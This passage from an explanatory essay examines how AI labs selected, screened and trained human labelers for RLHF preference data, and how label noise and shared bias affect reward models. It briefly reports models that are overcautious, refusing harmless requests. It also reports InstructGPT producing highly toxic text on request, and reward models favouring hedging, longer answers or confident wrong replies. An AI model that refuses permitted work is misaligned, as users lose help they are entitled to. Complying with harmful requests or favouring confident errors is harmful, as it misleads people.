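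Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on summaries, but researchers in other fields have tried parts of it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their labels. Both use the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, prompts, learning rate and KL penalty. One run gets its rewards from the original answers to a set of medical calculations, and the other from recomputed answers. This is the right design for testing labels, but summaries, unlike calculations, have no single correct answer.

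*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it tests training for the people who give the preferences. Participants watched pairs of short drives through a simple grid, where each move lost a point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. They might prefer the drive that collected more points, or the one that showed better decisions even if those decisions hadn't yet raised the score. Most learning algorithms assume that people compare drives in one particular way, and they learn the wrong reward if people use another.

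The researchers taught some participants to judge by points and others to judge by decisions. Each group's choices then closely followed the rule it had learned, and such training can make the learned rewards more accurate. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, though less reliably. In a follow-up, participants learned a rule and then had to apply it in a new setting. Training on one of the rules had no effect there, possibly because it had tired people out.

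So training can change people's labels enough to change what a model learns from them. But the participants knew exactly how many points everything was worth, and the training only taught them how to use those points to choose. OpenAI's labelers had to learn what makes a summary good, which is harder to teach and check.

### Experts and crowd workers

Other researchers have compared how different groups of people judge the same summaries, without training a model on the results. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that the experts in these studies usually have experience in summarization or language processing. Crowd workers, the alternative to experts, do small online tasks for pay and are much faster. The same paper mentions a team that collected 7,000 crowd ratings in one day.

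Fabbri and colleagues had five workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rate the same summaries as their three experts, with the same instructions. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts in their first round. But the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. OpenAI's 2019 figures for Reddit summaries show a milder version of this pattern, with labelers agreeing more often with each other than with the researchers.

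Crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for every quality. One summary, for example, read smoothly but contained unclear pronouns and factual mistakes. The experts gave it 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.4 for both.

After the first round, the experts reviewed each other's scores and rechecked their largest disagreements, and their agreement rose to 0.71. The rise probably came partly from correcting mistakes and partly from deferring to the others. Later analyses of the same ratings still find a gap between experts and crowd workers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) puts agreement between the two groups at 0.247 at most, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) finds that experts rank the summarization systems more consistently. The experts' second round may have widened both gaps, because the crowd workers had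 no chance to revise their scores.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) tested whether screening and a little training could close the gap, starting with 200 experienced MTurk workers. The workers studied definitions and examples, restated the instructions in their own words and rated three summaries, which the researchers compared with their own ratings. Only 26 made at most one mistake on each quality and passed an attention check. They were then asked to rate 40 more summaries, and 12 finished. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker found.

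Eight of the 12 then completed another task, scoring how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among workers who hadn't been screened. But when the researchers checked 50 of the questions against expert judgments, the screened workers' scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to quite good. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their process produces agreement but doesn't guarantee correct answers.

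Their workers saw good and bad examples at the start but had no ongoing discussion with the researchers. OpenAI's researchers stayed in discussion with their labelers and measured the labelers' agreement with them throughout the work. The results of this study support measuring agreement with researchers, since agreement among the workers alone would have made the screening look like a complete success.

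Hiring different people may matter as much as training them. *LongEval* (2023) reports a test in which people had to spot errors that researchers had inserted into summaries. MTurk workers with good records got 62% right, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience got 90%. OpenAI also began hiring through Upwork in 2020, so some of the improvement in its labels may have come from recruitment.

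Crowd workers can do better when researchers monitor them closely. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each set of summaries and required chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.7. The workers ranked human-written summaries above those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, between 66% and 90% of the time. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but GPT's and Claude's more coherent.

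Liu and colleagues argue that asking people only which summary they prefer confuses smooth writing with good content, and that this may be why earlier studies favored models over human references. Their own evidence is mixed, because their workers also ranked the human summaries first overall. Even if they are right, the objection does little to weaken the 2020 OpenAI result, because all of OpenAI's models already scored highly for coherence on Reddit posts, and the policies trained on comparisons gained most on coverage, which depends on content.

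## InstructGPT's screening test and its unscreened labelers

Labelers comparing summaries of a Reddit post can check them against the post, but InstructGPT's labelers compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers and often had no source text to check against. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story, and 11% asked for ideas. A prompt could be an instruction, a few examples of the desired result, or just the opening of a text to continue. Labelers had to work out what the customer wanted without knowing how the customer would use the answer. OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

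Some prompts also dealt with controversial or upsetting subjects. Labelers can't mark an answer down for an insult they don't recognize, and people from different backgrounds recognize different insults. OpenAI kept the onboarding and the shared chat room from 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues added a screening test to find labelers who could spot harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

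### The four criteria

| Criterion | What candidates did | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive text | Marked which prompts and answers could cause strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political | 75% agreement with the researchers |
| Ranking | Ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality | 75% agreement with the researchers |
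| Writing | Answered sensitive prompts that needed a careful reply | Average score of 6 out of 7 from the researchers |
| Range | Named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | None |

OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used the question about range as an indirect way to build a varied team. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the question fits badly with the rest of the test. A high agreement score shows that a candidate judges as the researchers do, whereas a wide range is useful because the candidate may notice things the researchers would miss. Candidates also rated their own range, and nobody checked their ratings.

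The researchers chose about 40 people from anonymized results. They made the final choice subjectively, so a candidate could miss a cutoff and still get the job. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many people applied, how many questions the test had or how many of the chosen labelers fell below a cutoff.

It is therefore hard to tell how strict the test was. If three quarters of the items in the flagging test were harmless, a candidate who never flagged anything would have scored 75%. The ranking cutoff looks more demanding, because OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of summary comparisons in 2020. But that cutoff would have been easy to reach if the answers in the test differed widely in quality.

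A cutoff also makes the chosen candidates look better than they are, because some of them pass by luck. Suppose that candidates would agree with the researchers 70% of the time on average in the long run, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the test has 50 comparisons. The candidates who reach 75% will average about 80% on the test but only about 74% afterward, unless training improves them. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

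Meta later published more detail about its own screening in *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates took four tests, one of which had 31 questions about grading and ranking answers. They had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of them. Someone who matches the team 80% of the time on average would still have about a 23% chance of passing that test.

Some evidence supports testing labelers on real comparisons, as OpenAI and Meta did. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment with 90 labelers in which real comparisons with known answers were better at identifying the good labelers than questions that told people which option to pick. However, the paper's method selects comparisons on which a reward model is very confident, so it mostly tests people on clear cases.

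### The unscreened labelers

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, without giving them the screening test. These held-out labelers judged the finished models but produced none of the training data.

The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the screened labelers. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what we'd expect if screening made labelers more consistent.

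This doesn't mean screening made the labels worse. The paper doesn't say whether both groups judged the same comparisons, and the held-out labelers had easier choices if they mostly compared InstructGPT with the much weaker GPT-3. In the 2020 project, labelers' agreement with each other varied by about ten points depending on which models had written the summaries. The screened labelers also worked through several versions of the instructions, and the researchers had looked for people with different areas of sensitivity, which could lower agreement too.

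Other projects have seen similar or larger changes in agreement without changing how they selected people. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge pairs of answers, with three experts on each pair. After pilot rounds and clearer instructions, all three agreed about correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 69.0% of comparisons when judging helpfulness alone, 66.5% when judging safety alone, and 61.7% when combining the two. InstructGPT's labelers also had to combine several qualities into one ranking.

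We can't tell from the agreement rates whether the screened labelers were better at judging sensitive cases, which was the test's main purpose. Sensitive content was rare in customers' prompts. Labelers recorded whether each answer contained content such as sexual material, violence or harmful advice, but most of these were too rare for the researchers to find significant differences between models. If 5% of comparisons were sensitive and screening raised agreement on those by 10 points, the overall rate would rise by only half a point.

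Choosing different labelers can matter a great deal in such cases. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But the new verdicts weren't necessarily better. To find out whether OpenAI's screening worked, researchers would need to give screened and unscreened labelers the same sensitive prompts and compare their judgments with those of people who know the topic or belong to the group concerned.

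Stiennon and colleagues had earlier tried leaving out labels from workers with poorer agreement rates and saw no benefit, which hints that dropping weaker labelers may not help much. But those workers had already passed the 2020 screening, so the worst candidates were gone.

### Did the model learn its labelers' quirks?

OpenAI used the held-out group mainly to check whether InstructGPT had merely learned the preferences of the people who trained it. InstructGPT passed this check, because held-out labelers preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did across all three model sizes.

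The test was easy, however, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests, none of them about a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Almost any reader, screened or not, would choose InstructGPT's answer. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few examples to help it follow instructions.

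A second experiment used harder choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided the training labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on four groups' comparisons, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the one left out. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their own training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 ± 0.9%. (The paper's appendix attaches these figures to the opposite cases, probably by mistake, since a model should be better at predicting people it has learned from.)

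The reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing when they predicted the preferences of labelers whose data they had not been trained on. They had learned mostly preferences that the groups of labelers shared, and a little about particular labelers.

But all five groups had passed the same screening test and worked with the same researchers, so the experiment provides no evidence about unscreened labelers or about any bias that all the groups shared.

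### The missing comparison with researchers

Ouyang and colleagues measured labelers' agreement with researchers during screening, but for the finished data they report only agreement between labelers. They compare their labelers' 72.6% agreement with the 73% agreement between researchers in the 2020 project. This shows that the labelers were about as consistent with each other as a different group of people had been on a different task. But labelers can agree with each other without sharing the researchers' standard, as the 2019 Reddit summaries showed.

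OpenAI did publish a labeler–researcher agreement rate for a project it released a few months earlier. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that searches the web to answer questions. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons and gave the same ones to every labeler. Researchers and labelers agreed 74% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so the check would have taken each person about 17 hours.

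A similar check would have been more useful for InstructGPT. Most of its comparisons had only one label because of cost, so the team couldn't find mistakes in them by looking for disagreement between labelers.

### A different standard for training and evaluation

Even perfect agreement with the researchers would have left a question about the standard itself, because they changed it during the project. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about."

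OpenAI put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT because the alternative was to teach the model to refuse some requests, and the researchers hadn't decided how. A request that is dangerous in one product may be fine in another, such as when a developer needs toxic text to train a filter. A model trained to refuse some requests might also refuse harmless ones.

As an exception, the evaluation instructions let labelers prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loans. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

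The finished model behaved much as the training standard would lead us to expect. In one test, the researchers had models complete sentences and used an automatic tool to score the results for toxicity, with higher scores meaning more toxic text. These are the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-3 | Trained on demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
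| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was the least toxic of the three models when asked to be respectful and by far the most toxic when asked to be offensive. Ouyang and colleagues say its greatest limitation may be that it usually follows users' instructions even when the result could cause harm. More careful labelers wouldn't have fixed this, because if the labeling instructions put helpfulness first, labelers who follow them closely will reward a helpful answer to a harmful request.

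A smaller example comes from an instruction to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Given a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced an answer that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. The researchers suspect that labelers had rewarded such hedging too generously and that the reward model had learned this from them.

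Labelers also have to fill the gaps in their instructions. Coyne argues that being told to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own views or the public's. All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but they may still have interpreted those instructions differently.

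OpenAI ran into this problem again with later models. It told GPT-4's labelers to reward refusals of certain kinds of requests, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) traces some of the model's remaining bad behavior to prompts for which the labelers' instructions weren't specific enough. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from another OpenAI experiment. Some labelers who ranked replies to users talking about self-harm preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people in other countries. These labelers may well have been sensitive to the subject, but they needed a rule about location. To correct the mistake, OpenAI would have had to relabel the data or collect more.

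OpenAI has since published much less about its labelers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the company's documents up to GPT-5 and found nothing further on how it selects and trains labelers.

### Anthropic's lighter approach

Anthropic, another AI company, checked its labelers far less than OpenAI did for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published a month after InstructGPT. Crowd workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They chose the more helpful and honest reply in one task, and in another they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

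Anthropic began with US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had the site's "Master" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers focused mainly on them. They read samples of the conversations and kept people whose writing was sophisticated and varied, expecting good writers to judge replies well too. They added workers from Upwork and ended up with about 30 regulars. Apart from banning a few people for very poor work, they didn't filter anyone by the quality of their labels.

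The researchers did little testing, but they talked to the regulars every day on Slack, including about difficult cases. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Anthropic considered the usual method of comparing labelers' answers with the researchers' own, but it was hard to apply to open-ended conversations. When workers reviewed each other's choices, those who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to choose between, so filtering on agreement could have removed some of the most valuable workers. OpenAI avoided this problem by giving every candidate the same screening test.

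The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of replies. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.55 for Reddit summaries in 2020. The researchers suspected the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

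Some of the disagreement was probably noise, because the largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, as in OpenAI's 2020 project. It also picked the better answer in 86% of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people in another study had averaged 75%. So labels from lightly checked workers were good enough to teach a model much of what the researchers wanted, although this reward model had also trained on votes from sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange.

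The reward model's worst mistakes on that test were about honesty. In one comparison, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, and the other gives a long, confident explanation with wrong numbers. The model strongly preferred the wrong explanation. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so they may have been unlike anything in the training data. But the workers had a similar weakness. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic's detailed instructions warned that the model invented websites. Daily contact and the written warning didn't stop this, and reading samples of the workers' own writing wouldn't have revealed it.

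Leaving workers to define harm also had a drawback. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the published dataset, found quality problems and no clear concept of harmlessness. Models trained on the data could become overcautious, and more so about some demographic groups than others. A screening test like OpenAI's might have caught some of the poor labels, but Anthropic would first have had to decide which answers counted as right.

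## More labels or more careful labels

From 2020, OpenAI paid for careful checking, while Anthropic relied more on the number and variety of its labels. The better use of money depends on what kind of mistakes labelers make. More labels can make up for less careful ones if the mistakes are random, and a short formula gives the number needed, but extra labels don't remove a bias that labelers share.

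### The value of a label

Suppose researchers want to know whether a summary of a Reddit post should include the question the post ends with. They collect comparisons in which only one of the two summaries includes it. A perfect judge would prefer the summary with the question in 60% of the comparisons and the other in 40%, a lead of 20 points. A real labeler makes the same choice as the perfect judge with probability a, and otherwise errs at random. The errors shrink the lead to 2a − 1 times its true size. If a is 65%, the lead is 6 points, and if a is 77%, it is almost 11.

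Individual labels vary about as much as before, so it takes more of them to detect a smaller lead. The standard error of a lead measured from n labels is about 1/√n, which means that the number of labels needed for a given precision grows as

$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

The researchers need about 2,500 labels at 65% accuracy, but only about 770 at 77%, for the lead to be three times its standard error. Each label at 77% accuracy is worth (0.54/0.30)², or about 3.2, labels at 65%. Improving the labelers therefore saves money if the more accurate labels cost less than about 3.2 times as much each.

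| Labeler's accuracy (a) | 2a − 1 | Labels needed to replace one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 25 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 11 |
| 72% | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 3.4 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.2 |

More careful labeling helps most when the labels are poor. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% quadruples the value of a label, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds only about a quarter.

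In practice, researchers can only compare labelers' answers with their own, which are sometimes wrong. If a labeler is right with probability a, a researcher is right with probability r, and their errors are independent, the chance-corrected agreement between them is (2a − 1)(2r − 1). The factor (2r − 1) is the same for every labeler, so it cancels out when we compare two labelers. A rise in agreement with researchers from 65% to 77% therefore also makes a label worth 3.2 times as much.

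Training a labeler is a one-time cost, so the cost per label falls the longer the labeler stays. OpenAI's 80 or so contractors in 2020 made about 800 comparisons each on average, or roughly 54 hours of work at four minutes per comparison. Ten hours of paid training would have added 19% to those hours. By the formula, raising agreement from 70% to 72% would have been enough to justify that cost, though this leaves out the researchers' own time, which was probably the larger expense.

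Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a version of the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They assume that each label has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round, and correct the loss for it:

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

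Averaged over the random reversals, this equals the loss on error-free labels. But dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies the randomness in the data. The resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Since ε is 1 − a, 1 − 2ε is the same as 2a − 1, and keeping this bound fixed requires n to grow as 1/(2a − 1)². The proof covers a simplified kind of policy and a known error rate. It also gives an upper limit on the error, so the true cost of noise could be lower.

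OpenAI used the ordinary loss, without correcting for label errors. *ROPO* (2024) derives the effect of random errors on DPO with that loss. If a share P of people prefer one answer and a share η of the labels are reversed, the model learns a preference of P + (1 − 2P)η. With 20% of labels reversed, a 90% preference becomes 74%. The preference is weaker but still favors the same answer, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. For a policy trained on a reward model, weaker preferences act much like a stronger KL penalty, which researchers can partly offset by lowering the penalty's coefficient, β.

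### Errors that more labels can't remove

Two groups of labelers could both be right 70% of the time but make different kinds of errors. The first group makes random errors on every kind of comparison, while the second is always right on 70% of comparisons and always wrong on the other 30%, perhaps because everyone in it likes long summaries. With enough labels per comparison, a majority vote in the first group is almost always right, but in the second group it is right 70% of the time however many people vote. The formula gives both groups the same value per label because it depends only on average accuracy.

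In less extreme cases, more labels can make the majority label less accurate. If each labeler has a 40% chance of being right about some type of comparison, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

When researchers estimate a lead from n labels, as in the example of the post's question, the expected squared error is

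$$b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

where b is the shared bias and v the variance of a single label, which is about 1 if we count a label as +1 or −1. A bias of 10 points (b = 0.1) is as large as the random error after only 100 labels. After 5,000 labels the random error is down to 1.4 points, and the bias is still 10.

Label noise matters more for features that are rare in the data, because the reward model has only a few relevant labels for each. But two summaries nearly always differ in length, and often in how much they copy. Tens of thousands of comparisons are enough to measure the labelers' preferences about such common features almost exactly, including any mistaken preferences.

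Applying the formula directly to the two OpenAI summarization projects would therefore be wrong. In two-way terms, researcher–labeler agreement on Reddit summaries rose from about 61% in 2019 to 78% in 2020, which would make each later label worth more than six of the earlier ones. But the 2019 labelers were probably applying a different standard from the researchers', and six times as many of their labels would have taught the model that standard more exactly.

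### What more labels did in 2019 and 2020

Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization policies on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, then had labelers compare the results on 1,024 texts from each dataset.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000-label policy preferred to 30,000-label policy | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000-label policy preferred to 15,000-label policy | 79% | 47% |
| Average ROUGE score with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels | 10.1, 11.0, 11.2 | 29.6, 27.0, 28.7 |

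On Reddit posts, the policy trained on the most labels easily beat the one trained on the fewest but lost to the one trained on the middle amount. On news articles, it beat the middle one and narrowly lost to the one trained on the fewest. With 1,024 texts, the standard error of each percentage is only about 1.6 points, so most of these differences are too large to be explained by which texts were chosen. They probably come from variation between training runs, and Ziegler and colleagues call the results on data volume "likely contaminated by noise".

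They also write that more labels significantly improve ROUGE scores on both datasets. That holds for Reddit posts, but on news articles the policy trained on the fewest labels has the highest ROUGE score of the three.

For continuing stories in a set style, extra labels made almost no difference. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 labels to the one trained on 20,000 in 48% of comparisons for happy stories and 47% for descriptive ones. Label noise is only one factor in how many labels a task needs. In a test with a simulated labeler that made no mistakes, a smaller model still needed 20,000 to 60,000 labels to do nearly as well as a policy trained directly on the true reward.

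The 2020 results are clearer because they measure the reward model and don't depend on a policy's training run. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out labels by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

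At that rate, five more points of accuracy would have taken about 23 times as many comparisons, or 1.5 million. At four minutes each, that is about 100,000 hours of labeling. (Accuracy measured against noisy labels rises more slowly than true accuracy, so the real benefit of each doubling was probably somewhat larger than 1.1 points.)

By the formula, reducing noise enough to raise agreement from 65% to 77% is like having 3.2 times as many labels, or 1.7 doublings. That would add about 1.9 points to the reward model's accuracy, roughly as much as doubling the model's size. If random errors had been the only problem in 2019, training the labelers would have been a useful but modest improvement. The stronger argument for training them is that it may have removed a shared bias, which neither more labels nor a larger model would have done.

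### One label per comparison

With a fixed budget, researchers can also choose between labeling many comparisons once and labeling fewer comparisons several times. Stiennon and colleagues tried the second option on the comparisons that had enough repeated labels. A single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers did so 77% of the time.

If the three labelers' errors had been independent and the researchers had always been right, the majority would have been right 81% of the time (3a² − 2a³, where a is the probability that a single labeler is right). At least three things could explain why the gain was smaller.

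| Assumption | Predicted agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|
| Independent errors; researchers always right | 81% |
| Independent errors; researchers also err, and agree with each other 73% of the time | 78% |
| 40% of comparisons are coin tosses; labelers are right 87% of the time on the rest | 77% |
| All labelers are wrong on 20% of comparisons; they are right 90% of the time on the rest | 78% |
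| Observed | 77% |

The last three assumptions all fit the figure, so we can't tell from it which is true, but they have very different consequences. If the researchers' own mistakes explain the shortfall, the labels are better than they look. If the cause is close comparisons, the errors matter little, because neither summary is much better than the other. But if labelers are making the same mistakes, the reward model will learn them. Separate evidence supports the first explanation. Two researchers agreed on only about 73% of comparisons between summaries by one of the imitation models, which is nearly enough to account for the shortfall by itself, though some shared errors could still be present.

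Whatever the cause, pooling three labels was poor value. Raising agreement from 72% to 77% makes a label worth (0.54/0.44)², or about 1.5 times as much, but three labels cost three times as much as one. Even with independent errors, the majority of three labels is never worth more than 2.25 labels on separate comparisons. OpenAI could easily generate new pairs of summaries, and a second labeler would have had to read the post anyway. The team therefore usually bought one label per comparison, "in order to maximize label throughput", apart from the shared items it used to check labelers. Training that raised one labeler's agreement from 72% to 77% would also have made each label worth about 1.5 times as much, probably for much less than three times the price.

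*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) studies this choice for models that sort images into categories. Its algorithm can identify unreliable workers even when no two workers label the same item. It trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often that worker agrees with the model, and then trains again, giving more weight to labels from reliable workers.

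They prove that for two categories, and with enough labels, labeling each item once is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In the bound behind this result, the number of labels needed rises faster with noise than in the formula above. With single labels, it grows as 1/(2a − 1)⁴, because the algorithm discounts every label for the worker's unreliability and so shrinks the signal a second time. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in experiments single labels were still best at much lower accuracy, including when only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. Single labels were also best on a set of photographs labeled by real workers, when the researchers held the total number of labels at 35,000.

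Khetan and colleagues assume that a worker's errors don't depend on the item, so their method doesn't account for hard cases or biases triggered by particular features. It also needs a model that is mostly right. If most workers prefer copied sentences, the model will learn that preference, and the algorithm will rate the few workers who disagree as less reliable.

OpenAI's larger reward model, trained on single labels, agreed with researchers about as often as a single labeler did (78% of the time). On the same summaries, a group of at least three labelers agreed with researchers more often, 84.4 ± 3.3% of the time. The gap between the group and the reward model could be due to chance, but it is what we'd expect if the model had averaged out only some of the noise in those labels.

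### Leaving labels out

Even if accurate labels are worth much more, discarding the worst ones doesn't necessarily help. Leaving out OpenAI's weaker workers in 2020 made no improvement, and Stiennon and colleagues found that it was better to include labels that labelers had marked with low confidence, even though the reward model learned less from them than from the others.

Adding weaker labels shrinks the average signal but also reduces the random error. When all labels count equally, adding a small batch of weaker ones helps if their rate of agreement with researchers is more than half as far above 50% as that of the rest. If the rest average 72% agreement, the cutoff is 61%. Even the least proficient labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, so their labels were worth keeping.

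OpenAI had already paid for the labels, so whether to keep them was a separate question from whom to hire. Labels from someone who agrees with researchers 62% of the time are just good enough to keep. But for the same price, a label from someone who agrees 72% of the time is worth more than three times as much. It was therefore reasonable both to dismiss the weakest labelers and to keep the labels they had already produced.

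Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at comparisons instead of labelers. From OpenAI's 2020 data, they took comparisons that several people had judged and made four training sets of 2,000 each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a balanced range, and one was selected at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons.

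The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate reward model. In one comparison that divided people, two summaries of a post about a road trip were about equally good, and each got 11 votes. But the most accurate reward model came from the set with a range of agreement, not the one with the highest. Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, and that a model can learn to spot such a summary from superficial features.

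They also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
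| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model learned to recognize factual mistakes from comparisons that people agreed on, and it learned more about coherence and relevance from a wider mix. The random set has the best average over the four qualities, so this is weak evidence for choosing a particular mix, though it is better evidence against keeping only items everyone agrees on.

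None of this tests careful labeling directly. People can disagree because they are careless or because the summaries are close in quality, and selecting items by agreement doesn't separate these causes. More careful labelers should agree more often on the same comparisons, even when the difficult ones are kept.

### Curated and very large preference sets

Newer datasets have taken both approaches much further. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by three to five people. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers, and questions in languages other than English to fluent speakers. Everyone wrote a short reason for each choice, and the rules prohibited using language models.

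Wang and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89, far above OpenAI's figures, but the two aren't comparable. They calculated agreement after keeping only the three judgments that agreed most on each item and dropping items where even those were far apart. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three of them would always agree. The effect is less extreme on the six-level scale they used, but much of the 0.89 could come from the selection.

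They then trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on different parts of the data. Both benchmarks in the table measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Training data | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General, science and programming (all in English) | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
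| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| The team's previous dataset | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

The science questions alone did as well as the whole dataset, which was eight times as large. Adding the comparisons in other languages to the English ones made the reward model worse on both benchmarks.

The two groups of labelers, from different companies, seem to have taught their models different things. When both answers were short, the model trained on English comparisons picked the right one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The accuracy of the model trained on other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why combining the data didn't help.

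The programming labels had a different problem. The team had told labelers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, so even careful labels measured something different from the benchmarks' programming questions, where only correctness counts. A model trained only on these labels did badly on those questions.

A reward model's benchmark score is also an imperfect guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. The reward model trained on other languages had the best RM-Bench score, but training with it raised the policy's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, only from 62.4 to 69.8. Training with the English reward model raised it to 87.0.

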